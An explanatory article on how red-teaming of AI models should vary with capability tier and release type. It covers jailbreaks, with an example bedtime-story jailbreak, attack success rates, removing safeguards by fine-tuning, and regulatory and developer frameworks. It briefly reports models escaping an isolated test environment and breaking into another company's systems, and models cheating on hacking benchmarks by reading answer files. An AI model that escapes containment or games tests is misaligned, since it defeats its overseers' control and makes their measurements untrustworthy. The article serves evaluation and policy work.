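# Tailoring red-teaming to a model's capability and release strategy

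## What red-teaming, capability tiers and release types are

Red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model. People or programs try to make the model do harm or to defeat its safeguards, and the developer learns what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. Developers report some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, results and safeguards. A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

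How to test a model depends partly on how capable it is and how people outside the company will get access to it. Capability tiers are the usual shorthand for capability, and release types for access.

### Where the practice came from

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army in 1812 adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified systems for weaknesses. Hackers later supplied much of the skill. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues)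 describes how companies that had once been more likely to threaten hackers than reward them began to hire them, and later to pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

In security work, a red team looks for flaws in a chosen target that an intruder could exploit, much as a penetration test does. It also examines the staff and procedures around the target, and questions the assumptions behind all of them.

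AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" and mostly narrowed its meaning. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Singh and colleagues found from 26 interviews and three public events that in practice it mostly means prompting, in which a tester or a program sends the model requests, reads the answers and adapts. However, one of their interviewees reported that people in security do not count tests for fairness or transparency as red-teaming. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat imitating a real adversary as the defining feature, and point out that a real adversary attacks the weakest part of the system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it.

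### The two questions

Red-teaming can test what a model can do without safeguards or how well its safeguards hold. A result means little unless the reader knows which of these the testers were examining. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, including trained refusals, input and output filters, monitoring, account checks and bans.

The industry's Frontier Model Forum, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, gives the two kinds of test different names and schedules them at different times. "Maximal capability evaluations" look for the upper limit of a harmful ability. Testers usually run them after the model has been trained to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails, because the model is then at its strongest. They may use every tool available, including fine-tuning, which is further training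 on examples the tester chooses. The Forum still wants testers to assume a specific attacker, such as a thief who has the model but little computing power to retrain it, rather than one with unlimited means.

"Safeguard evaluations" are run once the guardrails are in place, and again whenever the developer changes the guardrails, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Testers mainly use prompts. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes the same distinction. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes testing misuse safeguards alongside the institute's tests of what models can do.

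A model may be able to do far more than it will agree to do. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) compares GPT‑5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at certain security tasks. The Cyber version completed 95.0% of requests for advanced hacking work, while Sol completed 1.5%. Sol's low rate reflected refusals rather than a lack of ability, since it did best in the standard setting on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full working attack. Switching off the filters around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0%, so the refusals trained into the model were enough to stop nearly all of these requests.

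Assessing capability also involves marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. One way to estimate it is an uplift study, which compares how far one group gets with the model and another gets with, say, web search alone. The results depend a good deal on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants that found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself.

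### Elicitation, jailbreaks and attack success rate

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant and has trained it never to give away the recipe for its ginger biscuits.

The bakery first wants to know whether the assistant could produce the recipe at all. The assistant refuses when asked, but that doesn't show whether it could. So a tester takes a copy without the refusal training, shows it a few of the bakery's other recipes as examples, gives it a calculator for the quantities, lets it try fifty times and keeps the best answer. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A tester who asks only once and gets a vague answer will report that the assistant does not know the recipe, and may be wrong. CSIS likewise notes that performance in real evaluations varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. Elicitation can go as far as malicious fine-tuning,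 in which the developer retrains a model before release as an attacker would, to measure its worst case.

Next the bakery wants to know whether customers can get the recipe out of the version of the assistant they will use, which is trained to refuse such requests. A tester asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother bakes ginger biscuits and reads each quantity aloud, and the assistant writes it, quantities included. The request was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer what it was trained to refuse. If the same bedtime story also works for the shortbread, the fruit loaf and most other recipes in the book, it is a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across most requests in a domain.

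The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. If testers make 200 attempts and 14 of them yield the recipe, the rate is 7%. Customers can try more than once, though. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance, a customer who tries ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, of succeeding at least once. The bakery could therefore report 7% or 52% for the same assistant, depending on whether it counts attempts or customers who each make ten. The rate also depends on what counts as the recipe. A version that leaves out the ginger might be a success under a loose rule but a failure under a strict one.

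### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a category that a developer, law or guideline assigns to a model based on what the model can do, and it carries duties. OpenAI uses two tiers for dangerous abilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

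OpenAI rates each field of danger separately. In cybersecurity, GPT‑5.6 Sol is rated High, and GPT‑6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is OpenAI's first model rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. When OpenAI published these criteria in August, it had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it tightened its controls on that basis before the assessment was complete.

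Other schemes define their tiers differently, so a tier label is informative only alongside the name of its scheme. Anthropic's original policy paired capability levels with required protections called AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now includes a table of capability thresholds with the heightened protections that the company recommends for the whole industry.

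### Release types

A release type is the way others get access to a model. The most important difference between types is who holds the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. The types here follow Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, except that vetted access is separate from ordinary hosting.

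With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then run and retrain the model, and the developer can't recall it. For example, a copy of Meta's Llama downloaded years ago still works as it did then.

With hosted access, which some guidelines call restricted release, the model stays on its provider's computers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. GPT‑6 Astra is a current example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes safety measures that depend on hosting. The company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools, and it can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

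Vetted access is hosted access for users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked, often with a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026 through Daybreak, its vetted-access programme for security professionals. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited access to a small number of approved customers because of the damage the model could do if misused. Daybreak's controls include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with hardware security keys.

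In closed development, only the company's staff and a few outside testers have access to a model, and staff may already use it for real work. Astra was at this stage in August 2026, when OpenAI paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. A closed model can still do damage outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

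A research release shares findings or methods and is not meant as a product. Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers derived from Llama in 2023, is a well-known early example.

A model can move through several of these release types, or have two at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to offer the model generally while limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, and then to Daybreak members.

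### What attackers get and what developers keep

A model's release type determines what an attacker can do with it and what the developer can still do about it. In the table below, a patch is any change that fixes a weakness in the model or the filters around it, and recall means withdrawing the model from everyone. A fine-tuning service lets customers train private versions of a hosted model on their own examples without giving them the weights.

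| Release type | What an attacker gets | Monitoring | Bans | Patches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The attacker gets the weights and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. | The developer sees nothing, because the model runs on other people's machines. | A licence can forbid a use, but nobody can cut off a copy. | A corrected version protects nobody from an attacker who keeps the old one. | Recall is impossible once copies are in circulation. |
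| Hosted access | The attacker gets prompts only, plus a fine-tuning service where the provider sells one. | The provider can screen requests and answers as they pass through. | The provider can close an account, though the user may open another. | The provider can change the model or its filters for all users at once. | The provider can switch the model off. |
| Vetted access | The attacker gets prompts with weaker refusals, after fooling the checks or stealing an approved account. | The provider can screen the traffic and knows whose account it comes from. | A ban is harder to dodge, because it falls on a verified person or firm. | The provider can patch as with any hosted model. | The provider can withdraw the model, or return one customer to the ordinary version. |
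| Closed development | The attacker needs an insider's access, which may reach the weights and versions without refusals. | The developer can log all internal use, provided it has built the means. | The developer can revoke a staff member's or tester's access. | The developer can fix or retrain the model before the public meets it. | The developer can stop work on the model, unless someone has already stolen the weights. |
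| Research release | The attacker gets whatever the researchers published, from a demo page to the full weights. | A demo can keep logs, but downloaded weights report nothing back. | The researchers can block a demo's users but not holders of the weights. | The researchers can repair a demo, while downloaded copies stay as they were. | The researchers can take down a demo but cannot call back weights. |

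The "attacker" in the closed-development row could be a disloyal employee or an outsider with a stolen staff password, who has the same access. Since the Hugging Face break-in, a developer also has to count the model itself as a possible intruder. Stealing the weights moves a model to the open-weights row, because the thief has the same access as if the developer had released them. The developer can then control only its own copy.

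Fine-tuning services give customers more access to a model than prompting does, but less than having the weights would. A customer can try to train away the model's refusals, as someone with the weights could, but the provider can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model and refuse to serve it.

A patch usually fixes less in an AI system than in ordinary software, where a small change to the code often removes a flaw for good. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues note, so a provider usually blocks the particular attacks it has seen and makes new ones harder. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new attacks with automated tools. A provider can keep patching and retesting a model for as long as it hosts it. A developer that publishes weights can also keep finding jailbreaks, but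 its corrections will not reach the copies that attackers already hold.

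## Why one fixed testing regime fits poorly

A developer could run the same tests on every model, whatever the model can do and however people will reach it. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. The harm a model can do depends on its capability.
2. The attacks open to an adversary depend on the adversary's access to the model.
3. One fixed set of tests therefore wastes effort on weak models and misses the main danger in strong or open ones.

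Hacking tests illustrate the point about capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the hardest one, while GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

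Neither range would work as a permanent test. Testers could not now use The Last Ones to distinguish a model that barely beats a weakly defended network from one that beats a hardened network. On Zero Energy, Sol and a model with no hacking ability would both score nothing. The institute had to replace its hardest test within eight months.

A model's release type affects what attackers can do with it. A prompt-based test covers most of what an ordinary customer of a hosted model can try, but much less of what someone with downloaded weights can try, because they can also retrain the model.

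Capability and access also compound each other's risks. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards increased the dangerous work the models would do, and the increase was greater for larger models. Both families date from 2024, so the sizes of the increases are out of date, but the likely reason for the pattern still applies: a small model knows too little to help much with dangerous work, even when it doesn't refuse. A developer that adjusts its tests for only capability or only access will misjudge large open models the most.

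### What a refusal rate shows

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, has published results that show how widely models can differ on one fixed test. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), the company gave 1,849 prompts to six models in September 2026. People wrote the prompts, each a single request with no follow-up. The set covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

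The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 814 of them. Every closed frontier model had a violation rate under 16%, and the two best were each under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

For a hosted model, the refusal rate is a fair first estimate of what a customer would get on one try. It is less useful for predicting what a customer who keeps trying would get. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. However, a provider may notice an account that sends 100 attack prompts and close it. Nobody would be able to notice the same prompts on a downloaded model, so the same refusal rate gives less protection there.

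For an open-weight model, the refusal rate describes the published copy before anyone alters it. This is useful because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to retrain a model, and a company that builds a product on the published weights will inherit the model's behavior. A refusal rate of 44% means that a careless or lazy attacker hardly needs a jailbreak.

The refusal rate does not measure what a model will do once someone has removed its refusals, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that people can do this with open-weight models. Suppose two developers publish weights. Model A refuses 99% of Scale's prompts and can write working attacks on well-defended software. Model B refuses only 56% but can produce nothing beyond textbook scripts. Model A looks much safer by refusal rate. Once someone posts copies of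 both with the refusals trained away, A is the more dangerous model, because it can write better attacks and its 99% refusal rate does not apply to the modified copy.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested both the safeguards and the cyber ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not block offensive work, and it helped with attacks without pushback, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also found it significantly less able than the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. With the weights due for release, the ability finding was more useful, because an afternoon of retraining can change a refusal rate, while a large gap in ability is harder to close.

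Scale's numbers need caution for other reasons too. The company sells this kind of testing to AI labs, businesses and public bodies, so it gains if readers conclude that they need it. Its comparison is also less thorough than the method Oathout and colleagues recommend in the same article. They advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, having cyber experts judge whether the product is dangerous, and scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Scale's comparison did none of this and used 1,849 single prompts with an automated judge. I trust the broad ordering more than the exact percentages.

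A lower violation rate isn't always better. Most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders, and a port scanner is as useful to a company checking its own network as it is to an attacker. Scale therefore grades what the user asked for separately from how much the answer helped. Providing a working scanner counts as a medium-severity failure if the request concerned the user's own code, but as a critical one if the user had chosen a system to attack. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Open weights make the trade-off worse, because strict refusals still deny honest users answers but stop only attackers who can't or won't remove the refusals.

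### The Partnership on AI grid

If both capability and access matter, a developer needs a way to turn them into a list of tests. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from companies, universities, civil society and the media, offers a detailed one in voluntary guidance released on 24 October 2023. Partnership on AI (2023) names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the institutions whose people it consulted, so the largest developers contributed to the duties it sets out.

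It crosses three capability tiers with the four release types of open weights, hosted access, closed development and research release:

- **Specialised** models do a narrow task and carry little potential for harm. The example is a music generator.
- **Advanced** models include general chatbots, image generators, voice imitators and scientific models.
- **Frontier** models significantly advance on the current state of the art.

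In Partnership on AI's scheme, a developer picks a tier and a release type and gets a list of practices. The organization tells developers whose model straddles two tiers to choose the higher one. It labels each practice either baseline (a suggested minimum) or recommended (a step beyond that). The scheme has 22 guidelines, and only hosted frontier models get all of them.

The table below lists the guidance's red-teaming practices as they appear on its website. "Absent" means the list for that combination does not include the practice.

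| Tier and release type | Regular probing for new risks | Testing whether fine-tuning can undo safeguards | Dedicated red-teaming | Red-teaming by independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, open weights | Baseline | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| Specialised, hosted | Baseline | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
| Specialised, closed | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Specialised, research | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent |
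| Advanced, open weights | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Advanced, hosted | Baseline | Absent | Baseline | Baseline |
| Advanced, closed | Baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Advanced, research | Recommended | Baseline | Absent | Absent |
| Frontier, open weights | No list | No list | No list | No list |
| Frontier, hosted | Baseline | Absent | Baseline | Baseline |
| Frontier, closed | Baseline | Absent | Baseline | Recommended |
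| Frontier, research | Baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent |

"Dedicated red-teaming" is a separate item that covers misuse, social harms and unexpected failures, and continues throughout development. "Regular probing" is looser and means that the developer sets up a routine for finding new risks, by red-teaming or similar means. The table slightly understates the red-teaming listed for frontier models. For all three frontier combinations with a list, the probing item mentions external red-teaming, and under another baseline item, developers start small and red-team the model as they scale it up.

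Much of the grid follows the argument about capability and access. A music generator needs no dedicated red-teaming, however it is released. For advanced models, the fine-tuning test is a minimum requirement for open releases and for research releases, which often include weights. Hosted and closed models don't require it because their weights stay with the developer.

The fine-tuning test is recommended for a specialised hosted model but, for no obvious reason, not for an advanced hosted one, so the guidance is lighter for the more dangerous model under the same kind of release. The omission matters most for providers that sell a fine-tuning service. Partnership on AI's later checklist for hosted frontier models, issued in a November 2024 revision, still omits the test.

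The row for frontier models with open weights lists no practices. It instead advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and to consider open release once they have shown adequate safeguards. This is reasonable advice about whether to publish, but it doesn't tell developers what to test. A developer that follows it begins with hosted access, where the list has no fine-tuning test. When the developer later decides to publish the weights, it returns to the guidance, as Partnership on AI asks for phased releases, and finds the row with no list. The grid therefore never calls for a fine-tuning test, which bears most directly on what attackers will do with the weights.

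Some developers keep the hosted stage very short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Eleven days is long enough to find some jailbreaks but short for learning how people misuse a model, let alone retraining it in response.

The 2024 revision of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* partly addresses open models. It has a checklist for advanced models with open weights and describes evaluations in which testers fine-tune a model to make it as inclined as possible to do undesirable things. It reports a suggestion that open models should meet a higher bar than proprietary ones because developers can do less after release. It also assigns some of the work to downstream companies, such as those that adapt or host a model. But it mostly describes what providers "can" or "could" do, and it drops the labels that separated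 minimum practices from optional ones. The revision explains more than the earlier version but sets a less definite standard for judging whether a developer did enough.

The revision also seems to set a stricter standard for closed frontier models. The website only recommends red-teaming by independent experts, but the checklist from Partnership on AI makes it a baseline practice. This difference may be a copying error, because the closed-model checklist has a description of hosted access in its margin, its red-teaming items match those for hosted models word for word, and one of them refers to guidance on public reporting that the checklist does not contain. I would not rely much on the change.

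### Where the grid goes wrong over time

A frontier tier that depends on the current state of the art is a problem because models fall out of it without changing. In October 2023, GPT‑4 was among the strongest models available, and the guidance listed it as an example of an advanced model, leaving the frontier tier for more capable systems. Each new generation now pushes its predecessor down in the same way.

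Open-weight models are only months behind closed frontier models at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the more recent GLM‑5.3 six to seven months behind on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

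An ability that makes a closed model "frontier" in January may appear in an open-weight model in July, when it no longer exceeds what existing models can do. Unless something else keeps the July model in the top tier, it is classed as "advanced", and the advice against immediate open release no longer applies. Yet the July model can do everything the January model could, and more people can get hold of it.

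The risk that matters for a release is its marginal risk, which is lower if many other models can already do the same things. This supports the relative definition when those models are also open. But if they are all hosted with refusals, monitoring and bans, the first open-weight model to match them gives attackers the same ability without those obstacles. The relevant comparison is with what attackers can already get, and the best closed model is often a poor guide to that.

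A model below the frontier is not necessarily safe either. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper and more efficient models. A developer can partly avoid the problem by defining tiers by specific capabilities, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels, so that a model keeps its tier when a stronger one appears.

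The frontier tier is also too broad. The website lists four descriptions, and a model may count as frontier if it fits any one of them. One is that the provider lets the model execute commands or act directly in the real world, which the 2024 checklists call "agentic AI". Few products allowed this in 2023, but ordinary assistants now browse the web, run code and send messages, so nearly every agent fits the description. A modest model that books restaurant tables can therefore be in the same tier as GPT‑6.2 Astra.

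Oddly, all 22 guidelines apply to the restaurant agent if its provider hosts it, but no list of practices applies if the provider publishes its weights. The tier also depends on how the model is packaged, because the tier's description concerns what the provider enables through its own interfaces. A developer could avoid this criterion by publishing the weights without tools and leaving users to add the tools themselves.

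Agents need different tests because they can delete files or follow instructions hidden in a web page, and a tester who only reads their answers will miss both. But the ability to act is better treated as a reason to add tests of tool use than as proof of frontier capability. The tester of the restaurant agent should try to trick it into making a thousand bookings or giving away a customer's card number, but can skip testing whether it can find new flaws in web browsers.

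Closed and research releases have the lightest lists. An advanced closed model gets no dedicated red-teaming, presumably because few people can reach it, but developers now use such models in-house, where they can cause damage before release. The research category is weak because it does not depend on whether the weights are public. Partnership on AI describes research models as having limited function or performance compared with commercial ones. If the researchers publish the weights, an attacker has exactly what an open release would have provided. An advanced model released "for research" still needs no dedicated red-teaming or outside experts, although both would be required if the same weights were released as "open". A frontier research model does not get the fine-tuning test either.

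### The case for giving every model the same tests

These problems could lead a reader to give up on tailoring altogether, and there are good reasons to prefer uniform tests.

One advantage of a fixed regime is that it makes models comparable. Separately designed tests can't support a ranking, so a buyer or regulator who wants to know which of two models is harder to misuse learns little from system cards that describe different tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, tries the same jailbreak attacks on 54 models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt broke GPT‑6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the competing models. The break rate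 per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT‑6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Uniform tests also make it harder for developers to choose tests they expect to pass. Under the Partnership on AI grid, a developer could make its testing easier by labeling an advanced open release as research, which removes two of the four red-teaming practices and weakens a third. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers and found limited disclosure and uneven use of robust evaluations. If those companies had more discretion, they might mostly use it to produce better-sounding reasons for testing less.

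Tailored tests also take more work than a fixed test, which only has to be designed once. Tailored tests for biology or hacking need expert designers, whose time is scarce. The fixed test *XSTest* uses 450 prompts to check whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous lookalikes, and Stanford AIMS Lab's page for it lists scores for 81 models. A small developer can run such a set in a day, and so can an outsider without help from the developer.

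The same page marks XSTest as saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Many fixed tests become saturated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports results for six models on five safety tests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, scores ranged from 0.40 for xAI's Grok‑4 to 0.98 for GPT‑5. On the other four tests, no model scored below 0.92. The average obscures the one result that distinguishes the models, since Grok‑4 trails GPT‑5 by 0.58 on HarmBench but by only 0.14 overall. Including saturated tests in an average can make a comparison worse than leaving them out, because they dilute the results of tests that still separate the models.

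Fixed tests can also exaggerate a model's ability. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, had 22 frontier models attempt 23 hacking tasks from a benchmark and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from files on the test system. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but it makes the test harder for others to check.

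Even a fresh fixed test covers only what its designers put in. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared AI tests, states that it covers only listed hazards, uses single artificial prompts rather than sustained conversations, and produces results with substantial uncertainty. It is still useful for comparing models, but a good grade doesn't show whether a model is safe against an attacker who talks to it for an hour or retrains it.

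### A common core with tailored additions

A developer can keep the advantages of uniform tests without making every test uniform. It can run a common core of tests on all its models so that it can compare them. It can then add tests based on what each model can do and who will get it, to look for dangers the core would miss.

A common core of tests can take some account of how people access a model. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index that combines five evaluations, one of which checks whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. Every model receives the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests, and the score rewards refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, accesses each model the way a motivated attacker would. It tests proprietary models through their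 developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without the separate classifiers that might otherwise screen their traffic.

The adjustment is only partial. The index tests open-weight models with their trained refusals intact, although a motivated attacker would remove them, so the scores apply only to the published versions. The index also leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. Interested parties can also influence a common core. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make models. Still, a developer can't quietly swap the core for an easier one after seeing its own results, which is the main thing a uniform test has to guarantee.

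The additions need rules as well, or the developer's discretion comes back through them. The best rules turn on facts that an outsider can check and not on labels:

- If anyone outside the company will hold the weights, testers try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, whether the developer calls the release open or research.
- If customers can fine-tune a hosted model, testers attack it through that service.
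- If the model can run commands, testers give it tools and somewhere safe to use them.
- If the model does well on a modest set of dangerous tasks with its refusals out of the way, it moves on to harder tasks and to experts.

The last rule also limits cost. A music generator that can't discuss chemistry at all will stop at the modest set of tests, so the experts can spend their time on a model that passes them. Testers have to make a serious attempt to elicit the ability during screening, though, because a model may fail an easy task when the attempt is poor.

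Tailored tests can also produce comparable results, as long as testers use the same tests on every model of the same kind. Dombrowski and colleagues applied a shared set of safeguard-removal techniques to models of very different sizes, and UK AISI ran the same range on Sol and both versions of Astra. But nobody can put the results of unlike tests on one scale. A 2% jailbreak rate for a hosted model and a 30% score on dangerous tasks for a retrained open one measure different things, and no formula can combine them to show which release is safer.

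The core tests produce a single number that is easy to advertise, while the additional tests produce pages of detail, so a developer of an open-weight model may publicise its refusal score and bury the test in which retraining removed the refusals. The simplest remedy is to run the core tests' harmful requests again on the retrained copy and publish both scores side by side.

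## Deciding how capable the model is

A rule that requires harder tests for stronger models works only if someone can tell how strong a model is. Legislators have mostly judged this by how much computing power was used to train the model, and developers by what the model can do.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The EU AI Act has the best-known compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

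A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

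A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and can't get a more favourable result by choosing easier tests. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year. A small model trained on a large model's answers can gain much of the large model's ability. A specialised biology model may use a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations and still design proteins better than a chatbot that used far more.

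A model's ability also depends on how much computing power it gets when someone uses it, which test designers usually cap. UK AISI found that raising the cap changes an agent's measured capability, and even how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. The EU threshold is also too low to distinguish between the strongest models. GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Astra are almost certainly both above it, but only Astra could solve Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range. The law allows for some correction, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model is not one.

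A capability threshold describes the danger directly, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. In practice, though, nobody can check whether a model meets it until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers tried. The company that hopes to sell the model also usually runs the tests and interprets the results.

It makes sense to use compute to decide who must test and capability to decide what follows. OpenAI has a document for each purpose. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to the models that California and EU law cover, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The top two tiers for hacking are nearly the same in both, but the governance framework counts much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework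 addresses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The developers' frameworks

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets thresholds in three fields. The last column of the table gives OpenAI's rating of Astra in each.

| Field | High | Critical | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process itself when connected to equipment. | High |
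| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal. | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. | Below High |

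The threshold for novices compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the tier does not measure marginal risk today. OpenAI considers marginal risk separately. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

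At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results along with everything else known about the model, and company leadership makes the final decision, so no single score is enough to move a model up a tier. Once a model is rated High, OpenAI must also test its safeguards against the specific ways someone could cause the harm. For a model rated Critical, this work extends to development.

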